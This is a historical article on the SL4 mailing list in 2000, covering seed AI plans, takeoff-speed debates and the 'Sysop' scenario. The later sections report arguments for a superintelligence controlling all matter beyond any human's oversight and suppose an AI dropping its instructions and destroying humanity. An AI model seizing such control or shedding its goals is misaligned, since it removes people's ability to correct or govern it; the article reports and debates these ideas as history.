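# The SL4 mailing list in 2000: seed AI, the Sysop scenario and the founding of the Singularity Institute

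## How the SL4 list began and who it was for

SL4 was an email discussion list about artificial intelligence more capable than any human being and its effects on the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who was then 20, started it in 2000; Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message to 6 February. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person can discuss calmly. That July, he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (the Institute) to build such an AI. Brian Atkins hosted the list on his own server.

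Most of SL4's first members came from the Extropians list, an older email list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The Extropians leaned libertarian and were keener on technology than most transhumanists. Their list had once admitted only paying members, and nobody kept an archive of its early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, was greatly dismayed to learn that there was no archive.

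These people shared an interest in the "Singularity", a term they took from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Some people used the word for a general speeding-up of technology, but Yudkowsky used it for the technological creation of intelligence greater than human. He called someone who worked to bring that about a "Singularitarian".

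### The shock levels

Yudkowsky numbered his levels from zero to four and matched each to the technologies that a person at that level finds unremarkable:

- SL0 is the technology of everyday life, as the average person knows it.
- SL1 takes in virtual reality, living to a hundred and electronic commerce, the frontier as *Wired* magazine covered it. Programmers and early adopters live here.
- SL2 adds medical immortality, travel between the planets and major genetic engineering. This is the territory of the science-fiction reader.
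- SL3 adds nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), AI equal to a human, and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer so that it can run as software. Yudkowsky placed the Extropians here.
- SL4 is the Singularity itself, with planet-sized computers, minds redesigned from top to bottom, and the end of life as anyone knows it.

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that listed Yudkowsky as a Senior Associate, told readers of its notice *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* that they had probably found the right level when the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones flaky.

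People misread the scale almost at once. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, posted to the Extropians list in October 2000, Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone used the levels to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant the levels to measure what no longer shocked people. By that measure he put New Agers at about minus three, since pyramids could still impress them.

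As the "four" in its name indicates, the list was for people at level four, not everyone who found superintelligence fascinating. Many people with that interest would want to discuss whether superintelligence was possible or how terrible it would be. A member's later memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, gives Yudkowsky's reasoning as the author remembered it: most people cannot think coherently about technology too many levels above what they already know. On a mixed list, any argument over how to build a superhuman AI was therefore liable to slide back into an argument over whether anybody could. A list for level four could take the possibility as given and discuss how to do it.

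### The Singularitarian list

SL4 was Yudkowsky's second attempt to draw a smaller group out of the Extropians. He announced the first list, sing@onelist.com, to them on 5 April 1999 in a message headed *LIST: Singularitarians*. In it he asked people not to post before the official launch on Sunday, 11 April. The charter in the same message gives the opening date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", and Timelines repeats March, but this is a mistake, since 11 March 1999 was a Thursday.

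Yudkowsky wanted the new list to address three complaints he had about the Extropians list: members talked too little about what to do now, the people talking had no resources to do anything, and too many of the posts were poor. He approved each member himself, looking for "time, brains, influence, or money". He said openly that Singularitarians already had more than enough brains, so he would relax the standard of dedication for any millionaire who was mildly interested. Everyone else had to spell, reason and stay on topic, or he would remove them.

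Members could not discuss whether a future was desirable in principle, or techniques of personal improvement. They could not discuss philosophy and ethics either, except to cite a principle briefly against a specific proposal. Yudkowsky sent all such questions back to the Extropians list, which left mostly announcements, requests and business plans. A member with a broader opinion could post it as an article. One reader could respond and the author could answer, but then the exchange had to stop. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who wanted to continue should move to the Extropians list or produce a counter-article of equal quality at least a week later. Members could also hold votes, and 80% support allowed them to write "Singularitarians believe".

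These rules suited a list for investors but excluded the main questions of 2000, such as what a superintelligence should do with its power. The Extropians list allowed those questions, but it also included the people Yudkowsky had been trying to get away from. SL4 was a middle ground where people who had already accepted the premise could argue about them.

### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky wrote that premise down in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) on 1 January 2000, the same day as his strategy document, "The Plan to Singularity", and five weeks before SL4's first message. The surviving text is version 1.0.2, which he revised in April 2001. Its remarks on Friendly AI, his name for an AI whose goals are benevolent by design, are therefore later additions, and those on the Institute probably are too.

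In an earlier draft he had tried to make every principle a strict test that would hold even for a Singularitarian AI. The qualifications this required made most of the principles uninteresting. Four remained, and he called these definitional.

*Singularity* concerns what a person expects the event to be, anything from a vast economic boom to a change beyond which prediction fails. Yudkowsky did not require a particular answer and thought it should make little difference to what a person does. But he argued that in practice the answer changes the person a great deal, because anyone who has tried hard to imagine a much better mind starts to reshape their own to resemble it.

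Yudkowsky made *activism* central to his definition of a Singularitarian. In an older usage, the term meant someone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity, but he now required action to make one more likely. He graded that action at 25% for helping when an opportunity arose, 50% for looking for opportunities, and 80% for planning and creating them.

*Ultratechnology* holds that the Singularity is a natural event with technological causes. A Singularitarian may privately believe that it will trigger Armageddon, as long as the belief never shows in the engineering. A brilliant new philosophy does not count as greater-than-human intelligence, which requires better hardware.

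*Globalism* excludes anyone who wants a private Singularity. A person who hopes to upload first and leave everybody else behind is a "posthumanist", just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. Motives are irrelevant here. A Singularitarian may even expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity, as long as she expects to die with the rest.

Three of the four tests exclude people, but *Singularity* hardly works as one because it allows nearly every view of the event.

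The remaining five principles are descriptive. Yudkowsky thought most Singularitarians held them, but a person could reject any one and still be a Singularitarian. One of them, *apotheosis*, is the hope of endless growth for every human being. Here he wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that he was working to stop it. He also conceded that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of humans and might break them up for their atoms.

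*Solidarity* argues for haste on the grounds that someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and humanity can choose only which comes first. It prefers a superintelligence because, unlike a weapon, it can have a conscience. It argues that delay would leave people now living to die of old age, and that the coercion needed to enforce it would drive the work into secret, probably among rogue states or terrorists. It even suggests that humanity might be able to share the goal of a Singularity certain to kill everyone, since that would be a less pointless death than a war fought with nanotechnology.

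The argument is weakest on conscience. An intelligence can have a conscience, but the first one may not, as Yudkowsky himself had allowed under *Apotheosis*. If it is unlikely to have one, "as fast as possible" does not follow from the choice between weapon and mind, and how the mind was made would matter a great deal.

The principle of *Intelligence* calls for deference to smarter minds on moral questions. A Neanderthal could not have followed the arguments that now settle such questions, and Yudkowsky expected that someone smarter than he was would find arguments just as deep. Under *Independence*, each Singularitarian pursues the Singularity as a personal goal. Nobody has authority over other Singularitarians, and if all but one died, the last would carry on. A rich Singularitarian who funds another's plan is pursuing her own goal, so the planner owes her no gratitude. Yudkowsky admitted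 that this principle might reflect his own philosophy more than anybody else's.

*Nonsuppression* forbids trying to stop other people's technologies. He held to it for several reasons, although he expected nanotechnology to lead to a short planetary war. Everyone has some technology they would like to ban, so a community that starts banning will use up its energy on sabotage. A ban in the democracies would leave the technology to rogue states. Fear of one technology spreads to the next, so a law against nanotechnology would make a law against AI easier to pass. He also thought people cannot trust themselves to know which research the future will need. He made an exception for self-defence against a project that moved deliberately against one's own.

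In *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, on 11 October 2000, he recommended the Principles to another member of the Extropians list and, after looking them over, said they needed revision.

### The first year of SL4

SL4 began on the same free service as its predecessor. A message of 12 March has the address sl4@onelist.com in its header. On 22 June, turbocrazed (2000) forwarded a news story about a brain-like chip, and the message still ended with an advertisement from eGroups, which had merged with onelist. By 1 October the address was sl4@sysopmind.com, on Atkins's server, so the list moved between 22 June and 1 October, in the same months that the Institute was founded.

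The list's rules are easier to document for later years than for 2000. In February 2002 Yudkowsky told the Extropians, in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, that SL4 was a moderated "topic focus" list, as opposed to a "free speech" list, and that it preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. Around 2004 SL4's page for its chat room described the room as sometimes friendly to newcomers, "unlike the SL4 mailing list". It is uncertain whether Yudkowsky moderated as firmly in the first months, and some of the early mail suggests he did not.

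It is also unclear who belonged to the list. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* associates the period with Hal Finney, Christine Peterson, Max More, Eric Drexler, Robin Hanson and Ben Goertzel, but does not establish which of them were on SL4 and which only on Extropians. Goertzel was certainly on SL4. He ran Intelligenesis, which was building an AI system called Webmind, and on 1 October he answered a question on the list about whether runaway AI worried him. The message survives because Atkins (2000), in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, forwarded it to the Extropians list the next day.

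Goertzel did not much fear that an AI would turn evil from its own motives. He reasoned that such systems would grow up serving people rather than among predators and prey, and he worried more about the people. He attached several pages from a forthcoming book on how a society of Webminds might behave. A programmer could make each Webmind happier when the others were happy. But a single selfish Webmind in a compassionate society would have an advantage, and others would copy it. A global authority could not keep selfish ones out, because nobody owns the internet. The remaining option was ostracism, but that works only if Webminds can recognise selfishness, and selfish ones would learn to hide it. Goertzel did not claim to have solved this, but he put his trust in the ability of digital minds to revise themselves much faster than humans can.

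This is the kind of post a reader would expect from the list's name. It is about how such minds would treat one another and skips the question of whether they are possible.

### The thread on Bill Joy

Other mail was more ordinary. On 12 March 2000 a member called patrick sent SL4 a *Washington Post* story about Bill Joy, chief scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who was about to publish a long article in *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). In it he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species, and he traced his alarm to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The *Post* reported his concern that these technologies could copy themselves, so nobody could recall a mistake. He also thought they were far easier to obtain than nuclear weapons, so the danger lay in "rogue individuals" rather than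 rogue states. When asked how he would stop it, Joy stumbled and trailed off.

The reply in the archive came three weeks later from Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*, who signed as chief executive of Fact Technologies. His answer was that humanity should extend its control of the universe through "social automation", using a technology the company was developing, and should hold back the growth enough to keep its essential humanity. He thought this automation would reinforce human social traits because it would spread only through voluntary commerce. His working example was a telephone assistant with the secretarial skill of a high-school intern.

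On Yudkowsky's scale a telephone assistant is level one at best, and the message is partly an advertisement. It also gives no reason why Joy's rogue individual would respect limits set by commerce. Two messages are a small sample, but they show that in the spring of 2000 nobody was restricting SL4 to people at level four. Members of the Extropians list reacted faster and more to the point. By 13 March, in *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), they were discussing member M. E. Smith's prediction that many there would object to Joy's assumption that the end of humanity can and should be prevented.

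Yudkowsky gave his own view of Joy the following February, again on Extropians. In *Re: Bill Joy again*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the threats were more or less real, but that Joy's "unworkable" remedies showed he was in permanent future shock. This view applies *Nonsuppression* to a specific case, since Joy wanted people to relinquish the dangerous research and Yudkowsky thought relinquishment would fail.

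### Closure and archive

By April 2001 the discussion had moved closer to the list's purpose. Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: [isml] Making HAL Your Pal*, pointed Extropians to recent SL4 discussions of an open-source "seed AI", a program that could redesign itself, and of how the Institute should handle the press. The list ran for years before it faded. In March 2011, when it received little but spam, a member's proposal to close it formally drew a mixed and muted response.

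Messages from 2000 survive in a copy of the archive on the website of Wei Dai, a later participant. Its pages are marked as generated in July 2013. In this copy, the June message about the chip has lost its subject line, and stray Chinese characters replace some of its apostrophes. Other SL4 mail, like Goertzel's, also survives in the Extropians archive because somebody forwarded it there. That archive holds two incomplete copies of the 1999 announcement of the Singularitarian list, one missing the permitted topics and the other missing the email addresses.

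## Seed AI and the Plan to Singularity

"Seed AI" was Yudkowsky's term. In November 1999 Rob Harris, a member of the Extropians list, dismissed the idea that such a program might become humanity's enemy, and Yudkowsky replied on the list with a definition. A seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture, the way its parts work together. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the extra intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or is clever enough to invent nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) added that it would start out less intelligent than a human.

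Yampolskiy (2015) pointed out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that computer scientists have dreamed of self-improving software since their field began. Most programs that improve, however, are not seed AIs. According to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, Arthur Samuel described machine learning in 1959 as giving computers the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed. Such a program can get better at draughts without getting better at learning, because its learning method stays as the programmer wrote it.

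An optimising compiler, which translates a programmer's code into fast machine instructions, comes closer. Given its own source code, it can produce a faster copy of itself. But the copy applies the same optimisations as the original, so a second round gains nothing. A seed AI would have to find new ways to improve itself each time.

Even then the gains might run out. Suppose that an AI's first redesign adds 10 points to its ability, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on. The total gain never passes 20, however many times the AI redesigns itself. If each gain is instead a tenth larger than the last (10, 11, 12.1), ten redesigns add about 159 points. In general, if each gain is *r* times the one before, the total approaches 10/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise.

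In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the same choice with three quantities: intelligence, power (the available hardware) and efficiency (how much intelligence the AI gets from that hardware). A more intelligent AI can make its code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent still. If extra intelligence brings almost no extra efficiency, the AI has "bottlenecked". At what he called the "Transcend Point", each gain leads to another at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going. He guessed that this point would come when the AI understood its own architecture, since until then it could only speed up the abilities it already had. Years later, his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* still treated the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue.

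### The race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI soon because he expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity otherwise. In the Plan, he argued that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, that AI was the most likely way to create an intelligence greater than human, and that such an intelligence could prevent the catastrophe. He concluded that a seed AI had to come first, by 2010 and preferably by 2005.

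In an appendix he explained the method behind this, which he called "navigation". A navigator estimates how each action changes the probability of each future, multiplies that change by how good or bad the future is, and picks the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, one action gives a 30% chance of a war fought with nanotechnology and a 50% chance of a Singularity. Another gives a 20% chance of the war and a 45% chance of the Singularity. If nothing else matters, the second action is better as long as the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good.

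He based the first premise on a comparison with the Cold War. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lacked them. He feared deliberate war much more than "grey goo", an accident in which self-copying machines get out of control. But he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos", and could find no account of nanotechnology's stages of development or what each would make possible. Without such an account, it is hard to say whether, or when, attackers would get useful weapons before defenders got protection.

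His dates had the same weakness. He estimated when each technology would arrive if the world continued at its current pace and none of the other advances on his list sped it up. For nanotechnology he had put the midpoint at 2012, with a 95% chance of a date between 2002 and 2020, but recent breakthroughs and investments had moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. He expected AI in 2020. The ten-year gap made the Plan urgent, but if nanotechnology arrived in 2020, at the late end of his range, AI would arrive at about the same time even without the Plan. He had also written that navigation is the wrong tool when small changes in the estimates change its recommendations.

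The second premise depended more on which technology money could speed up than on projected dates. Uploading, projected for 2040, was too far off to come first. A headband linking brain and computer was projected for 2020, the same year as AI, but he considered AI easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. But elsewhere in the Plan he wrote that a transhuman AI would need more genius than any single breakthrough in history, and that hard work alone rarely produces breakthroughs. More programmers would help with the coding, but it is much less clear that they would supply the genius.

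The third premise has the same weakness as the principle of *Solidarity*, because an AI that could prevent the war might not be willing to. Yudkowsky thought humanity could not be picky "at all" about what kind of Singularity it got. He defined failure as an event that destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System. By that definition, an AI that killed everyone and survived would not be a complete failure, though he added that billions of deaths would probably count as a partial one.

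### From Flare to Elisson

Yudkowsky worked out the technical path backwards from the finished seed AI. The first item was Flare, a new programming language. It would use XML, which puts labelled tags around each piece of information, for programs, data and the state of a running program. A person or an AI could annotate any part of a program by adding tags. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he admitted that describing it was "aggravated vaporware". The first release, Flare Zero, would leave out features that programmers would seldom use.

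Alongside Flare came Aicore, a general framework for reasoning. Programmers would extend it with "domdules", short for "domain modules", each of which handled one subject in four ways. In a domdule for cash flow, one of Yudkowsky's examples, these might work as follows:

- *Represent*: data structures mirror the things in the domain, such as invoices and payments.
- *Notice*: small routines attach simple facts to them, such as that a payment is late.
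- *Understand*: the AI connects those facts to causes and goals, so that the late payment matters because wages are due.
- *Invent*: the AI starts from a goal, such as staying solvent, and designs a way to reach it.

Aicore would supply the reasoning that all domdules shared. For example, an AI that already knew how to look for anomalies could, with a little experience, look for them in cash flow. Yudkowsky cared most about the domdule for source code. The human brain has a visual cortex but nothing similar for programs, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. An AI with a "codic cortex" would perceive code directly.

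Yudkowsky's model for a seed AI was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which improved other heuristics, and it had done well at tasks from game-playing to circuit design. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and the only attempt anyone had made at a whole artificial mind. He found this comforting because it meant there was no long history of failure, but that reasoning leaves out nearly everything else AI researchers had tried.

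Like Eurisko, Chrystalyn, the first version of Aicore, could not program new domains for itself, so a human would still have to write each domdule. Its advantage over Eurisko would be public code, which thousands of programmers could work on.

Later versions were meant to combine the language and the AI. Flare One would add the missing features and let programs run on several processors at once. Flare Two would build Aicore into the language, so that the AI could use existing software libraries and catch programmers' silly mistakes. Aicore Two would come with a "Planetary AI Pool", where AIs around the world could exchange heuristics. For example, if one word processor learned to offer the date when a user kept a diary, others could download that heuristic. Yudkowsky worried that the pool would produce all its interesting results in the first two days, like the shrinking series in the illustration.

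The self-optimising compiler would come after a few years. Yudkowsky credited the idea to Dan Clemmensen, a fellow Singularitarian. An AI that understood Flare would translate machine code into Flare and back, giving it access to every part of its own program. Unlike an ordinary compiler, it would partly understand what the code was for. Yudkowsky still expected it to produce only a superbly optimised version of an existing design.

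In Aicore Three, domdules (domain modules) would learn to connect with one another without human help. Yudkowsky thought real intelligence might emerge unexpectedly at this stage, so this version needed a nearly complete goal system and almost all the precautions meant for the final AI.

The final AI was Elisson. Its programmers would explain every part of it, including the reasons for the design, in terms it could understand and change, and would give it the goal of thinking better. If it showed flashes of creativity and then reached the limits of its hardware, the Institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, for perhaps two million dollars. Yudkowsky also wanted a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He expected a superintelligence to use these to develop full nanotechnology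 within two weeks, though he added that he was no expert and could be "totally off base".

### Volunteers, an industry and the bill

No single project had the resources to build all this. In June 1999 a member of the Extropians list asked Yudkowsky whether he had started, and he replied that he first had to ensure there would be an internet able to run a seed AI and a community of programmers able to write one. By the time of the Plan he had given up on running it across the internet, mainly because such a public project would attract regulation, but he still wanted the community of programmers.

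He took the Web as his example, where small teams had written the basic protocols and everyone else had supplied the content. In the same way, the Institute would run Flare and Aicore as open-source projects, and businesses would write domdules for profit. He planned to offer these businesses cheaper software rather than promise them artificial experts, a promise that had disappointed investors in AI before. Companies would use the AI to find bugs and cut development costs, and their work would train it in the skill it needed to rewrite itself, whether or not they believed in the Singularity.

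Yudkowsky worried that, if the project succeeded, AI could take over most programming and cause mass unemployment. He thought widespread AI might be nearly as bad as nanotechnology. He therefore wanted to speed up stabilising uses such as teaching and leave the most disruptive ones alone. The Institute probably could not have enforced this once anyone was free to use the code.

He gave more thought to patents. A patent on an essential algorithm would last twenty years, well past his deadline, so he proposed a "patentleft" licence requiring anyone who built on Aicore to let open-source projects use any resulting patents. If a government banned the work, the project could move to Australia or China, or continue anonymously.

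He was not worried about publishing his ideas, because he thought anyone bright enough to build part of Aicore without his help would also be bright enough to judge the consequences. This contradicts one of his own rules of navigation, which is to assume that in any large group at least one person will do the thing you are worried about.

The schedule began with Flare because it was easier to build and explain than Aicore, although only Aicore was essential. Yudkowsky hoped to release Flare Zero within six months to a year and to have Chrystalyn do something impressive after two or three years. He did not expect many users for four years, which made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". If an AI gold rush had begun by then, he thought six more years should be enough for the rest. He made no schedule for those six years, which were simply the time left before 2010.

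Yudkowsky estimated that volunteers could start slowly without funding. About $100,000 would pay for a proper start, with one developer working on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore, and $300,000 would keep them going for at least three years. Around $10 million would pay for full development teams. With $100 million to $1 billion, the Singularity Institute should "definitely" reach the Singularity. He warned that even the order of magnitude was a guess. One of his few reference points was the Foresight Institute, which had spent $404,000 in 1997.

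### "Coding a Transhuman AI"

The theory behind Elisson was in a separate document. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, had posted a half-finished version to the Extropians list. He said it was prompted by a challenge from Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would lead straight to something far greater. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, announced a new version to the same list on 18 May 2000 with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In a notice on the same web page as Foresight Institute's *Name This Server!*, he described its subject as how to build a general intelligence and the particular problems of one that modifies itself.

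On the Extropians list, Hal Finney questioned whether the coding cortex was anything more than an optimising compiler. He argued that improving code beyond small local changes requires a deep understanding of its purpose, which an unintelligent fragment of a brain would not have. Dan Fabulich replied that the fragment could do part of the work but needed the rest of the brain to give it something to do. This is a fair defence of the design, but it means that the AI needs general intelligence before it can make the improvements that are supposed to give it more.

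Yudkowsky also changed his strategy in the new version. He now thought a seed AI might need far fewer resources, so a private team could build one in three stages without the support of a wider industry, and he marked much of the Plan obsolete. Yudkowsky (2001) described such stages to SL4 the following August in *Milestones for GISAI*. In the first, the AI works toward general intelligence while modifying itself unintelligently. In the second, it uses that intelligence to understand its own design and rewrites itself in machine code. In the third, teaching largely replaces programming and brings the AI's skills up to human level.

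In the early steps, programmers would write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and see whether the AI could form it again. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn noughts and crosses partway through these steps.

Goertzel had version 2.2 by late October 2000, but it still lacked the promised section on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had set the main paper aside in September to write that section as a short companion piece. According to Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, the companion piece had reached 740 kilobytes by April 2001, while everything else came to 360. The rest had doubled in size since May 2000, but most of his effort had gone into the goals a seed AI should have.

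### Evolution or design

Eugene Leitl, a regular on the Extropians list, did not believe that people could write a seed AI by hand. He favoured evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to many candidate designs, keep the best and repeat. In May 2000 Leitl told the list that evolution had produced electronic circuits much more compact than a human designer's, though he conceded that the method did not yet scale to complex tasks. In September he asked Yudkowsky how a human team could get past the complexity barrier without evolutionary algorithms.

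Yudkowsky replied, again on Extropians, that evolution is the special case of intelligent design "in which intelligence equals zero". He saw no reason to test millions of unintelligent mutations if a seed AI was available to test millions of intelligent ones. Later that day Matt Gingell pointed out that evolution is interesting as a starting method because it does not assume that an intelligent machine is "lying around already".

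Gingell was right about the question Leitl had asked. Yudkowsky had explained how a seed AI would improve, while Leitl wanted to know how anyone would get the first one. Yudkowsky answered that human programmers would supply the initial intelligence, but this does not lower the complexity barrier. In the three stages he described in 2001, Eurisko-style heuristics improve one another in the background before the AI can think, so he too had found a use for improvement without understanding. Leitl had not won the argument either, because he had no evolved system that could handle a complex task.

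### How fast it would grow

Goertzel accepted that an AI could become more intelligent than people, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how quickly. They exchanged comments on SL4, and on 24 October 2000 Yudkowsky summarised the disagreement for the Extropians. By his account, Goertzel imagined an AI that would slowly become more intelligent while still working within a human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid increase was more likely. He hoped to persuade Goertzel of this, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for it.

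Yudkowsky had argued in the Plan that an AI near human level would become much better at programming, and would therefore pass that level quickly. In 1998, More's doubts had led Yudkowsky to consider whether an AI might instead stall there. All humans have roughly similar intelligence, which might mean that every mind meets a bottleneck at that level. He replied that evolution wires human brains, and that its limits need not apply to a mind that can redesign itself. He still allowed that an AI short of hardware might stay at human level for years, though for no more than ten.

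These arguments concern whether each gain leads to another, but speed also depends on how long each redesign takes. An AI that spent a year on every step, waiting for new chips or experiments, could follow the rising series and still look like Goertzel's. Yudkowsky's request to overdesign is easier to accept, because safeguards ready for a fast rise will also be in place for a slow one. He later told SL4 that anyone concerned with safety should assume a "hard takeoff" could begin even in the first of his three stages. He defined this, without specifying a speed, as self-improvement that needs no significant human help and does not stop until the AI is well beyond human intelligence.

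Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2008. Hanson began with companies that make tools for improving other tools, and argued that such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

Both of the Plan's dates passed without a seed AI or a nanotechnological war. The AI that arrived came from training large neural networks, whose abilities are stored in billions of learned numbers rather than in hand-written domdules. When such a system works on AI, it mostly writes the software that trains and runs its successors, with people still involved. Its effect on the pace of progress is in dispute, even within one laboratory. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that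 the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

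## The Sysop scenario and the objections to it

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to become powerful enough to run the Solar System, and in 2000 he proposed that it should act as a "Sysop". The word is short for "system operator", the administrator of a shared computer, who lets users do what they like with their own files but stops them from deleting anyone else's. A Sysop would do the same job for the physical world. Most of the surviving argument from 2000 about this "Sysop scenario" took place on the Extropians list.

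### What a Sysop would control

*Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000), sent to the Extropians on 12 March, briefly describes the Sysop. It would let every human upload and become more intelligent, and it would not let anyone harm anyone else. Some of the people it protected would become superhuman minds themselves, so it would have to stay more intelligent than any of them. It would also need either overwhelming physical defences or a "Sysop API" through which everyone else had to act.

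An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program can make to another. A game on a phone, for example, can switch on the camera only through the operating system, which can block the request. Under a Sysop, physical actions would work the same way. Someone could turn her own asteroid into a palace, but if she tried to drop it on a neighbour, nothing would happen. Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, quoted a later message in which Yudkowsky said that people would own and control their "computronium", matter arranged for computing, but that trying to violate another citizen's rights would produce an "API error". In the same thread, he wrote that all matter in the Solar System would be "SysopMatter", except perhaps unmodified living bodies. Nobody would notice until they tried to attack someone without that person's consent.

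The Sysop would leave everything else free. Yudkowsky expected that inhabitants could achieve any goal that did not conflict with the Sysop's as easily as the Sysop itself could. But he suggested at least one rule that went beyond stopping attacks. In September 2000 he proposed that nobody should create a child without enough computing resources to run it at a reasonable speed until the end of the universe. Otherwise, minds running a million times faster than today's might reproduce and use up the Solar System within hours.

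No human would be in charge of a Sysop, so it would not be a world government. Alex Future Bokov, another Extropian, proposed that an "Earthweb", a network combining human judgements through markets and reputations, could hold the same controls. Yudkowsky replied on 19 September that this was too much power for any group of people, including the whole planet. He argued that power might corrupt them, and that even benevolent people, himself included, were "just not that smart". He also expected any such human-designed system to be easy to break into.

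Yudkowsky wanted to instruct the Sysop to be friendly while preserving individual rights, not to create the best possible world. He thought that building such a Sysop was the best he could do. It would have to let people make bad choices about their own lives, while an AI told to produce the best world could overrule them whenever doing so increased the total good.

### The debate with den Otter

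D. den Otter, a member of the Extropians list, had a different plan for surviving the Singularity. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, his reply of 13 March, den Otter (2000) proposed that a group of people should upload themselves at the same time, after tests on rodents, dogs and monkeys, with a "dumb" computer running the procedure. They could then leave in separate space capsules, or share one computer and fight or merge inside it. He would switch on a superhuman AI only in a desperate situation, such as grey goo eating the planet. Yudkowsky tried to persuade him that even a completely selfish person should prefer a Sysop.

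According to Yudkowsky, they agreed that an AI's motives were a matter of chance, and that it might be nice or might wipe everyone out. They also agreed that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code.

If coercion is impossible, it is not obvious how a Sysop could have instructions. Yudkowsky's answer was "momentum". If advanced minds do not all end up with the same goals, a mind may keep the goals it started with, for lack of anything better to do. Programmers could give such a mind good goals and would not need to coerce it, because it would not want anything else. If all advanced minds do end up with the same goals, nobody can change that, and an uploaded human will end up with those goals too.

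Den Otter answered that any rational mind wants to survive, that control over its surroundings helps it survive, and that other minds are therefore uncontrolled risks. Yudkowsky thought this got the logic backwards. An AI that wanted to manufacture shoes might destroy humans as a threat to its goal, he argued, but an AI whose goal was to protect humans could not do so by destroying them. On 15 March den Otter clarified that he meant the AI might drop its instructions altogether, through a fault or some unknown feature of alien minds, and that destroying humanity would then no longer be illogical. Three days later Yudkowsky accepted that worries about other goals displacing the original ones were legitimate, but he still called the argument from survival "simply bankrupt".

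### A peace treaty for a thousand minds

Yudkowsky's best argument started from den Otter's own plan. Suppose a thousand people upload successfully and become superhuman minds. If defence is stronger than attack, they are all safe, but Yudkowsky thought the history of weapons made a defensive advantage very unlikely. If attack is stronger, they fight until one is left with the entire Solar System, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the survivor.

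Instead of fighting, the thousand minds could divide the Solar System into equal shares. The winner of a war would have a thousand times as much matter as a mind with one share, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with it. If the whole is *k* times as enjoyable as one share, fighting is worth *k*/1000 shares on average and a reliable treaty is worth one, so the treaty is better whenever *k* is below 1,000. Since the minds cannot trust one another, they need something trustworthy to enforce the treaty. A program that does this is called a Sysop.

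This is a good argument for a reliable Sysop, but Yudkowsky did not have one to offer. On 14 March he put its chance of working at 30% or more, against 0.1% for any given uploader, and compared the choice to opening one of two boxes. On those odds, someone who only wants to survive should choose the Sysop. Someone who also wants resources, and is indifferent to risk, should choose it only if having everything would be less than 300 times as enjoyable as having a share. Yudkowsky later pointed out that under a Sysop den Otter would be sharing with all of humanity, and would get about 10^47 particles instead of 10^56, or a billionth as many. If enjoyment grew with the square root of the matter available, having everything would be about 32,000 times as enjoyable as having the share, and he should fight for it. If every tenfold increase in particles added the same amount of enjoyment, having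 everything would be only about a fifth better, and he should accept the Sysop.

Den Otter asked where the percentages came from. The 0.1% came from assuming a thousand evenly matched fighters and one survivor. Yudkowsky admitted that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air", then defended a range of 10% to 70%. He based the upper limit on how little anyone knew and on the puzzling absence of other civilisations in the sky. He defended the lower limit by arguing that nobody knew enough to be more than 90% sure that stable goals were impossible.

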